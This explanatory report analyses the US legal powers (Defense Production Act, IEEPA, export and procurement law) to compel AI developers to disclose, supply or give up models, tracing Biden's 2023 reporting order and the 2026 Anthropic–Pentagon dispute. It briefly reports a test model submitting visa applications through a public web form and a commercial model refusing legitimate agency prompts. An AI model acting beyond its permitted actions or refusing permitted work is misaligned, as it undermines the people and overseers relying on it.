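# US emergency powers to compel disclosure of, or seize, a private AI capability

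## A hidden AI capability and the powers a president might use

United States law gives the president several ways to force a private company or person to disclose, hand over, sell, withhold or stop using something that bears on national security. Congress wrote many of these powers during the Cold War, with steel mills, weapons patents and foreign bank accounts in mind. Since 2023, two presidents have used or threatened to use them against developers of artificial intelligence (AI).

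A hidden capability is an AI system, or an ability of one, that insiders at a company control and that neither the public nor the government knows about. Insiders are people with privileged access to the developer's unreleased systems, from a single researcher to the chief executive. This is a harder case than the AI disputes of 2026, in which the developer had already announced the model. The insiders hold the model weights, which are files of the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the system. Officials who suspect that such a system exists may want to learn about it, use it, stop it or take it, and no single statute covers all four.

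An unreleased model can give its holders an advantage because nobody else has it, most clearly in finding software flaws. Early in 2026 the AI company Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was adept at this, and O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that officials were concerned hackers could use that skill against critical computer networks. A flaw known to only one party stays usable until the software's owner finds and repairs it. Defenders could run the same search if they had the model, but they have no reason to hurry if they don't know it exists. A model unusually good at AI research might give a similar lead, since its holders could use it to build the next one, though nobody knows how large that lead would be.

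Until the summer of 2026, AI companies alone chose who could use their strongest models. Anthropic gave Mythos to a handful of partners, and OpenAI ran a similar program. In June, as O'Brien reported, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers whom the Trump administration had approved. By mid-July, according to the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), officials were deciding which companies and agencies could have the newest systems, although a White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private releases. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described this as a shift of power from the companies to the government. That shift depended on the companies being open with the government about their models. Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a review of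 up to 30 days before a model's release and described participation as voluntary. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's technology council, said officials heard about Mythos because Anthropic's chief executive came to Washington in April and told them.

### Seven kinds of demand

A government can make seven different demands of the holder of an AI system. Each has its own legal basis, and most do not depend on a declared national emergency.

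| Demand | What the holder must do | Main statute | Declared emergency needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Answer questions, produce records, testify | Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 | No |
| Supply | Accept a government order and fill it first | Title I of the DPA | No |
| Suspension of access | Cut off some or all users | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | No |
| Freeze on property | Stop all dealings in it | International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 | Yes |
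| Forced sale | Sell a foreign-held business or stake | Section 721 of the DPA | No |
| Secrecy | Keep an invention secret and go without the patent | Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 | No |
| Seizure | Give up possession | Several older statutes | Depends on the statute |

These powers differ in what they give the government. Blocking, the legal term for a freeze, forbids anyone to deal in the property but leaves title with the owner, so officials who block a model get neither a copy of it nor the right to run it. Seizure gives the government possession, but it also brings in the Fifth Amendment, which requires just compensation when the government takes private property. Suspension leaves the weights where they are, though its effect can be broader than its wording. When a federal directive in June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company took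 both models offline altogether. A secrecy order forbids disclosure, so it would have little effect on an insider who is already hiding a model.

In practice, disclosure comes first, because officials cannot place an order for a system, freeze it or seize it without some idea that it exists and who has it.

### Four questions for every case

We can compare the powers by their trigger (the fact or finding that the statute requires before anyone may use the power), whom the government can order, what it can demand, and who reviews the order.

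A statute's triggering condition often determines whether the president can use it at all. IEEPA, for example, covers property in which a foreign country or foreign person has an interest, and there may be no such interest in a model that American employees of an American company keep in an American data center. It also matters whether the government can order only the company or also an individual researcher, who may hold a copy of the weights without the company's knowledge. The statute's wording determines what the government can demand, and a power to inspect records about a model does not obviously include a power to take the model.

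An order can end before a court rules on whether it was lawful. The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 lasted from June 12 to June 30, 2026, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, and many lawsuits take longer than that to reach a judgment. When a court does rule, the outcome can depend as much on the statute behind the order, and the court that Congress assigned to it, as on the facts. Harris and Cho report that in Anthropic's separate suits over its designation as a supply-chain risk, one court permanently blocked a key designation, while an appeals court upheld another.

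### The Defense Production Act

Three of the seven demands rest on the DPA, the 1950 statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Congress has since repealed four of its seven original titles, leaving Titles I, III and VII (Baker, 2021). In *A DPA for the 21st Century*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Baker concluded that the act is broad enough to cover AI.

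Title I gives the president powers over priorities and allocations. The president may require a company to perform a government contract ahead of all its other work, require any person capable of performing such a contract to accept it, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities". The threshold is low, since the president need only deem the step "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Most uses of Title I are routine. According to Baker, the Defense Department alone used it more than 300,000 times a year.

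The same section also sets a stricter test, which requires the president to find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) presents this finding as a condition on Title I in general, but the statutory text Baker quotes requires it only for controlling "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". An order to one developer for one model would not control general distribution, so under that text a president could probably act by meeting only the lower threshold. Title I also excludes contracts of employment. The government can use it to make a company prioritize government orders for its services, but not to conscript a researcher as an employee.

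Title III of the Defense Production Act (DPA) funds the expansion of production through loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies. It has grown large, with the Defense Department requesting about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for fiscal year 2027. Grabow (2026) objects in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, that administrations of both parties have used the act to subsidize favored industries under an ever wider idea of national defense. Title III is of little use for a hidden capability because it offers inducements, which an insider can decline.

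Title VII is a mixed collection, and the parts that matter most for AI are in it:

- Section 705 lets the government carry out industry assessments and, if necessary, use subpoenas to get at records and facilities. President George H. W. Bush warned in 1992 that in peacetime the provision "would intrude inappropriately in the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses. Companies can ask for confidential treatment of what they hand over, which the president can override in the interest of national defense.
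- Section 706 gives federal district courts jurisdiction to enforce the act and to enjoin violations. Baker found surprisingly little litigation outside foreign investment, with most of the leading cases dating from the 1950s. A company that fought a DPA order today would have few modern precedents to cite.
- Section 708 allows voluntary agreements among competitors that might otherwise look anti-competitive. Trump used it in June 2026 for makers of munitions, as Defense Daily reported in *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*.
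- Section 721 is the basis for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. It belongs to the same act, but CFIUS runs separately from the rest.

Most of the act is temporary. Under its sunset clause (*Termination of chapter* in the U.S. Code), Titles I and III and most of Title VII end on a fixed date unless Congress changes it. The exceptions in Title VII are the protection from liability for people who comply with DPA orders, the voluntary agreements and the foreign-investment review. If the date passes, the president keeps the power to force a foreign owner to sell but loses the powers to compel supply under Title I and disclosure under Section 705, which matter most against a domestic company with a secret capability.

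Congress has recently extended the expiring parts of the Defense Production Act a few months at a time. They lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress did not renew them until November. The next deadline was January 30, 2026. The annual defense authorization act of December 2025 moved it to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Section 2004 of H.R. 6500, a stopgap funding bill, moves it to December 11, 2026, in the text printed in the Congressional Record (2026). The president signed the bill on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

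The DPA provisions that were due to expire on September 30 are still in force at the start of December 2026, and now run through December 11. Government funding runs out the same day, but a new stopgap that extended only spending would let those provisions lapse. Around the end of November, lawmakers had not agreed on a plan. CBS News, in *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*, called another stopgap apparently inevitable and reported that the White House had suggested one through March 31. The annual defense bill, which has carried DPA extensions before, could also extend them, but it had not reached the Senate floor in late October, according to The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight.

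### Declaring an emergency

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president declares an emergency by issuing a proclamation or executive order, sending it to Congress at once and publishing it in the Federal Register. The act does not define an emergency or require Congress to vote beforehand. The declaration makes available only the powers that Congress placed in other statutes, and the president must name the ones he means to use.

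An emergency lapses after a year unless the president gives notice that it continues, and presidents have renewed many of them year after year. Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, so opponents usually need two thirds of both houses.

Among the main statutes for the seven demands, IEEPA is the only one that always requires an emergency declaration, which must concern an "unusual and extraordinary threat" whose source is wholly or substantially abroad. Title I, section 705, foreign-investment review, export controls and secrecy orders are all available without one. (A pending House bill, H.R. 7688, would confine Title I to declared emergencies and disasters.) The phrase "emergency powers" is therefore a little misleading, since a president could do much of this to an AI developer without declaring an emergency.

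### How courts judge a claim of power

If the company sues over a presidential order, courts usually start from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the 1952 steel seizure case. The opinion sorts presidential actions into three categories according to what Congress has done.

Presidential power is greatest where Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication. A section 705 demand for a developer's records on its computing capacity would fall in this category if it stayed within the statute. Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, Jackson saw a "zone of twilight" in which the outcome depends more on events than on legal theory. An order requiring every developer to give federal testers access to its unreleased models might fall in this zone if no statute authorized or barred it. Power is at its "lowest ebb" where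 the president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. Jackson put the seizure of the steel mills in this category because Congress had provided other ways to deal with the strike.

A president will nearly always point to a statute and claim to be in Jackson's first category. Under the major questions doctrine, courts want clear words from Congress before they read a statute as granting vast executive power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), for example, the Supreme Court refused to read a little-used provision of the Clean Air Act as permission to shift the country's electricity generation away from coal. If a court finds that the statute doesn't clearly grant the power, the president lacks authorization from Congress and falls into one of the weaker categories.

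The doctrine would matter most for sweeping claims of power over AI. A demand for one company's records looks like an ordinary use of section 705, but a claim that the word "services" in a 1950 statute lets the president direct how every leading developer runs its models looks much more like the readings the Court has rejected. How far the doctrine applies to national security is disputed. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had not used it in that field, where Congress often means to give presidents wide discretion.

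## The 2023 order that made AI developers report to the government

President Joe Biden used the DPA in its milder form, to demand information from AI developers. On October 30, 2023, he signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Most of the order assigned work to federal agencies, but Section 4.2 bound private companies. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from developers of the largest AI models and owners of the largest computing clusters.

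Biden declared no new emergency to impose the reporting requirements. The order invoked the Defense Production Act as a whole, "to ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". (A separate rule on identifying foreign cloud customers relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.) The reporting provisions did not let the government stop a training run, delay a release or take a copy of a model.

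### Who had to report, and on what

The duty to report on models applied to companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. The order used this term for a large general-purpose model that performs well at seriously dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if the public version had safeguards against such uses.

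These companies had to report on three subjects:

- their current and planned training of such models, including how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and who possessed the model weights, and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response

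The question about weights comes closest to addressing the problem of a hidden capability, since a full answer would list everyone who has a copy, though a company can list only the holders it knows about.

Until the government's standards institute issued guidance on red-teaming, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. The order did not require them to run those tests, so a developer that had never checked whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon had no result to report.

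The duty to report clusters was wider, covering "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities" that acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster. They had to report its location and total computing power. A cluster is also harder to hide than a model file. A cluster at the order's threshold would need roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, assuming each does about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training.

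The order directed Commerce to decide which models and clusters were large enough to be covered by the reporting requirement, and set interim thresholds until it did. These were measured in operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. A model was covered if its developer had used more than 10^26 operations to train it, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, presumably because such models are much smaller and their most feared use is more specific. A cluster was covered if it sat in a single data center, had fast enough links between its machines and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second.

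Computing power is an imperfect stand-in for danger, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody knows yet what the model will be able to do. Because the interim thresholds were based on computing power, they did not cover a general-purpose model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, even if its developer knew it had a dangerous ability.

### What section 705 allows

Section 4.2 did not say which part of the DPA it relied on to require the reports, but Commerce later named section 705. That section, titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The president may also require reports and record-keeping, inspect books, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. These powers apply to "any person", so the government could subpoena a single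 researcher without going through the employer.

The president has wide discretion, but the demand must be necessary or appropriate to enforcing or administering the DPA. Congress amended the section in 2003 to confirm that this includes gathering information for studies of whether the country's industrial base can support the national defense. The section also requires regulations ensuring that, before officials make a demand, a competent authority has defined the scope and purpose of the inquiry and officials are sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. These conditions would not stop an inquiry into a model that officials only suspect exists. Officials could, for example, define the scope as all training above a certain size in the past year.

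If someone refuses a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish disobedience as contempt. Willfully failing to comply with section 705 is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large AI company, so executives would worry more about contempt and prison. A company would not commit this crime if it left a model out of its report because an employee had concealed it, since the omission would not be willful.

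An insider who receives a subpoena may bring a lawyer and make a record of his testimony. The Fifth Amendment also lets him refuse to give answers that could incriminate him. Section 705 once granted immunity from prosecution to people it compelled to testify, but Congress removed that clause in 1970 in the same act that created a general immunity statute. Prosecutors would now have to use the general statute to compel the testimony. A company has no privilege against self-incrimination and must produce its records.

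Section 705 lets the government inspect "property", and officials could argue that this includes model weights on a server. Even if a court agreed, the section does not expressly authorize the government to keep or use what it inspects. A company can usually keep original documents on its premises by supplying certified copies or by agreeing with the government on what the documents contain.

An official who willfully leaks information that a company gave in confidence faces the same maximum penalties as a person who willfully withholds it. This matters to AI developers because a list of their security measures would be valuable to a thief.

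The DPA's provisions conflict on how long the power lasts. Section 705 lets the president use it while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", but the act's sunset clause ends section 705 itself. If Congress misses the December 11 deadline, the government could claim that it still has two years to demand information, and a company could reply that the two-year provision expired with the rest of the section. The sunset clause seems the better guide, because it lists the sections that survive and 705 is not among them. Section 706 preserves suits and prosecutions over liabilities that arose before a lapse.

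### From a survey to a standing rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, sent out a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline. Three days later, Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the scheme was starting and that the Biden administration was also looking at legislation in Congress.

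The survey went to companies the bureau had identified as developing or planning to develop the models in question. This seriously limits its use for finding hidden capabilities, because a survey reaches only the companies that officials already know to ask. A standing rule requires anyone who crosses a threshold to report without being asked.

The bureau proposed such a rule on September 11, 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). It would have changed the order's interim scheme in several ways.

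| | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Any model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Any training run of more than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Clusters | 10^20 operations a second, in one data center, with links above 100 gigabits a second | More than 10^20 operations a second, with links above 300 gigabits a second and no single-site condition |
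| Timing | "On an ongoing basis" | Quarterly, looking six months ahead |

Dropping the single-site condition would have made it harder to avoid the cluster rule by spreading machines over several buildings. The bureau also specified that cluster speed should be measured "without sparsity", which excludes the higher speeds that chips reach by skipping zeros. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, so a developer could not halve its total by counting the pair as one.

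A company or individual that had crossed a threshold, or planned to within six months, would have emailed the bureau on a quarterly date to say so. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct any incomplete answers, and seven days to reply to any further questions. The questions would have covered the topics in the order, and the bureau added one more for other information about a model's safety and reliability, or about activities or risks that raised national security concerns. A company that fell below the thresholds would still have had to confirm this each quarter for seven quarters.

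The bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds when it published the proposal, and that the model threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, which comes to about 330 hours per company if all 15 reported.

### A worked example: 29 days and seven hours

A cluster exactly at the reporting threshold has a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If the developer achieves 40% of the maximum, or 4 × 10^19 operations a second, it takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations. So anyone who could train a reportable model that quickly at that utilization would already have had to report the cluster, provided that it met the networking and location conditions.

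The developer might then fine-tune the finished model, which means training it further on a narrower set of data. If this takes 10^24 operations, 1% of the original computation, the same cluster needs 25,000 seconds, or just under seven hours. Yet this could be the step that matters most, because it might remove the model's trained refusal to help with dangerous requests or sharpen its skill at finding software flaws.

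Whether the fine-tuned model was reportable depends on which operations count. The executive order covered "any model that was trained using" more than 10^26 operations. The most natural reading counts all the training that went into a model, so the fine-tuned version includes the base model's 10^26 operations and stays above the threshold. On this reading, even if the developer had stopped the original training at 9.95 × 10^25 operations, the fine-tune would have brought the total to 1.005 × 10^26. But the order did not mention fine-tuning, and a company could have argued that it had trained two models and that the second took only 10^24 operations.

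The proposed rule would have given that company a stronger argument. It counted operations per training run, and it defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning. Under that definition, the seven-hour fine-tune looks like a separate run at one hundredth of the threshold. One could still argue that the original training and the fine-tuning were a single process, but this is harder if they happened months apart. California's later disclosure law avoids the problem by expressly adding the two together.

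The difference might not have mattered much for a developer that had already reported the base model, because the bureau could ask about fine-tuning in its follow-up questions. It matters more for someone who starts from weights another company trained or a copy an insider has taken. That person could fine-tune the model in under three days on a cluster a tenth as large without crossing either threshold in the proposed rule.

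Even a reportable run could finish long before the government heard of it. If a company decided on April 16 to begin a 29-day run that it had not been planning on April 15, its next notification would be due on July 15, two months after training ended. The bureau would send its questions after that, and the company would have another 30 days to answer. The six-month forecast would shorten the delay for a company that planned ahead and reported honestly.

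### Can a supply statute support AI oversight?

The order's critics included the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, and the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes. They objected that Congress wrote the DPA to secure supplies for national defense, not to oversee AI in general.

The act's text gives this objection some support. Section 705 covers information needed to administer the DPA, which is mostly about production. The act's definition of national defense includes military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling and space, but does not mention AI. The Trump administration could at least point to the words "energy production" when it turned to the act in October 2026 to raise fuel output, a plan described in CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. Connecting an AI safety report to defense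 supply takes a longer chain of reasoning.

Commerce laid out its reasoning in its Federal Register notice. Makers of aircraft, tanks, signals-intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already use AI, and more capable models could improve all of these. To make sure defense manufacturers can get such models, the government needs to know who is building them and who has the hardware to do it. It also needs to see test results, because an unreliable model could cause accidents in military equipment, and to know about security, because an enemy could disable or manipulate a poorly protected model. Foreign adversaries or terrorists might also use the models, so the government needs to know about dangerous abilities in order to prepare the industrial base to counter them.

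The early steps are persuasive, because counting the companies in an important industry and asking about their capacity is close to the purpose Congress wrote into section 705 in 2003. The last step is much weaker. If the government can demand test results about biological weapons because the defense industry may one day have to respond to such weapons, it is hard to think of a dangerous product that section 705 would not reach.

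Defenders of the order could also point out that Commerce has long used section 705 for regular surveys of industries' workforce, finances, supply chains, technology and research, usually at the request of the Defense Department or another agency. Companies must answer them. As recently as November 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement that the bureau and the Department of War would survey about 500 manufacturing entities on obstacles to additive manufacturing, the industrial form of 3D printing. The January 2024 AI survey resembles these inquiries in form. A permanent duty to report every quarter, with a catch-all question about national security risks, looks more like regulation, though it would not have restricted what anyone could build.

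The major questions doctrine would probably not have helped the critics much, because a reporting duty for at most 15 companies, at 330 hours each, is a small burden compared with the sweeping schemes the Supreme Court has struck down under it. A company would have had a better chance if it had conceded that Commerce may survey the industry and disputed only the questions about dangerous capabilities, arguing that they have too little to do with administering the DPA. No court appears to have ruled on these arguments before the order was revoked.

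### Revocation, and what is left

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. Three days later he signed another order telling officials to review what agencies had done under the revoked order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with his new policy. He did not need a vote in Congress, because a president can revoke a predecessor's executive order alone.

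The proposed rule never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as not finalized in a copy collected in mid-November 2024. The order it was meant to carry out was revoked two months later. The thresholds then no longer applied in federal reporting law, and AI developers had no duty under the order to report training runs, clusters or test results.

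Commerce still has the authority behind the reports. The bureau's notice traces its section 705 authority to Executive Order 13603, a general delegation of DPA powers from 2012, rather than to Biden's AI order. As long as section 705 and that delegation remain in force, Commerce could send AI companies a new mandatory survey without a new AI order from the president. It would first have to define the inquiry and check that no other agency already had the data. The statute's confidentiality rule also still protects the answers that companies gave in 2024.

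The Trump administration again wants much of the same information, mostly without compulsion. Its June 2026 order asks for early access to models, and *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes the order as a sharp change of direction. In September, six technology companies signed an accord with the White House promising audits, risk reviews and third-party evaluations. This accord is also voluntary, and Trump called it "self-policing", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). It is unclear to outsiders which models the government's current framework covers, because the administration had not published it as of mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026).

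In October 2026 the White House went further and told AI companies to report security incidents involving their models and fix them. Its Super Intelligence Force, a new interagency group, called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays coverage by Axios. The article doesn't mention how compliance would be checked or any penalty for not reporting. It describes one incident that came to light because Anthropic, the developer, told the State Department that a test model had submitted 19 visa applications through a public web form in August, and one more in May. If a company withheld such reports, the White House could use section 705 to subpoena them and have a court enforce the subpoenas, at least until December 11.

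## The 2026 threat to force Anthropic to supply its model

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he might use the DPA to make the company supply its Claude model to the military without two restrictions on military use. The part of the DPA he threatened to use was much stronger than the one behind Biden's reporting order, which Trump had revoked thirteen months earlier. Hegseth never issued a DPA order. Three days after the threat, the government banned Anthropic's products instead.

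### From a contract clause to a federal ban

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had dedicated models called Claude Gov, on looser terms than commercial customers get. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), those terms allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human making the decision.

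In the fall of 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made this general policy in a memorandum ordering officials to write "any lawful use" into all contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

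Anthropic refused to allow Claude's use in autonomous warfare because it thought the model was not yet reliable enough and a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, it argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not rule them out. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

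The department objected to giving any supplier a veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to a restriction. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei told the department before the ban that the company did not object to that use. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, argued that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system leaves the military uncertain about what the system will do.

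A commander can't stop during an operation to ask a company for permission, which is a good reason not to buy from Anthropic. It is a weaker reason to compel or punish the company when other suppliers are available.

At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

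At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump ordered on social media that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Defense Department and similar users six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

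As part of the ban, Hegseth declared that Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time. Neither named a statute that would let them enforce this demand for continued supply.

### What Title I lets the government demand

According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I of the Act. Title I's main powers of compulsion are in 50 U.S.C. 4511(a). Critics of Biden's order could ask what safety reports had to do with defense supply, but that objection is weak when the military wants a model it already uses.

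Agencies regularly use the section to put government orders first, including orders for software and IT services. The power to make a company accept a contract goes further, because the company may not have wanted the contract.

The allocation power is the broadest, because the president can use it "upon such conditions" as he thinks national defense requires. During the Korean War, officials used it to divide aluminum, copper and other critical materials between military and civilian production. Officials have barely used it since, according to James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces. A president who wanted to allocate an AI service could therefore rely on broad statutory language but very little precedent.

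The Commerce Department's rules on priority orders are more favorable to companies. Under 15 C.F.R. 700.13(c), a company may reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". It may also reject an order if the buyer will not meet the company's "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Both protections apply unless Commerce directs otherwise, so an administration determined to compel a company could remove them, though the Defense Department would need Commerce's help.

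It is unclear whether the statute itself lets the government demand something a company does not normally make. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have said that it does. Baker disagrees because he thinks Congress would have to state such a power clearly and did not. Nobody had to settle this question for ordinary defense orders, but it matters for AI because the government may want a different version of the product from the one on sale.

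### Three possible orders

Title I would almost certainly have covered an order for Anthropic to process the Pentagon's requests to Claude ahead of those from other customers. Anthropic already sold the service, and the order would have changed only who waited when computing capacity ran short. But it would not have helped Hegseth, because faster access to Claude would have come with the same two restrictions.

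He wanted the same model without the restrictions, and the result depends partly on what counts as the product. The government could argue that Claude is a set of model weights, and that removing a contract clause would not change them. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of the service it sells, and that it does not offer unrestricted Claude to anyone.

Under the Commerce rules, Anthropic would have a ground for refusing whether unrestricted Claude is a different product or the same product on different terms. In the first case, Anthropic does not supply that item, and in the second, the government is a buyer that won't accept the regular terms of sale. The government could argue that Anthropic had no fixed terms because it had already loosened them for the military, but the two disputed restrictions had been in every version of the military contract.

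The government would have had a better chance with the allocation power, because its reference to "conditions" could cover the terms on which a company provides a service. Rozenshtein thought this breadth arguably favored the government, but he agreed with Charlie Bullock, who has analyzed how the DPA applies to AI, that neither side was certain to win. Rewriting a software company's contract is very different from dividing up scarce copper, which weakens the government's case. The major questions doctrine would also give a court a reason to read the power narrowly.

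Facts that later emerged in court would have helped the government with this second order. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the usage policy was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technologically or see how the department used the model. If the contract was the only obstacle, an order removing it would have given Hegseth what he wanted without any change to the model's weights.

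But a model's training can also make it refuse tasks that the contract permits. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using an ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. If Claude Gov had refused to help with an autonomous weapon, deleting a contract clause would not have changed its behavior. The Pentagon would have needed a third kind of order, requiring Anthropic to retrain the model.

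This would have been the hardest order to defend. Anthropic gave evidence that nobody can update a deployed Claude model like ordinary software, and that the company has to train a new model to replace it. That makes a retrained Claude look like a new product, so Baker's objection applies fully. The government's best reply is that the DPA's definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item, and that Anthropic is plainly capable of the work.

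The nearest precedents are the cases of 2015 and 2016 in which the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one, a magistrate judge in New York denied the government's request, saying it wanted "authority that Congress chose not to confer". The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural statute that fills gaps in courts' powers. Congress wrote the DPA expressly to compel production, so the government would start from a stronger position than the FBI did. The cases still suggest that judges are reluctant to make a company build something that defeats the purpose of its own product.

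Anthropic could also have made a First Amendment argument. If choosing how a model responds is an editorial decision, then forcing a developer to train away its model's objections to autonomous weapons makes the developer express values it rejects. The Supreme Court accepted in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends. The argument is stronger against retraining than against a change of contract, which would not alter the model's answers.

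An order to retrain Claude would also have posed practical problems. Title I excludes employment contracts, so the government could order Anthropic to retrain the model but could not force the researchers who knew how to work on it. Officials who feared that Anthropic might secretly sabotage its models would also have had to trust the company to build a new one.

A company that has never offered a model to anyone can say that the model is "an item not supplied", so the default rule protects an unreleased model better than it protects Claude.

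### Two designations, two courts

After February 27 the government relied on procurement law instead of the DPA. Hegseth signed designations under two statutes on March 3, and Anthropic received the notices the next day. Both statutes let the Defense Department exclude a supplier that threatens the security of its information systems. In *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) found only one publicly reported use of either statute, a September 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties.

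The definitions of supply-chain risk are similar but not identical, and the lawsuits turned partly on the differences.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" |
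| Prior notice to the company | None | Normally 30 days |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Latest ruling | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked Trump's directive, Hegseth's wider ban and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. On August 27, she gave Anthropic summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on most of its claims.

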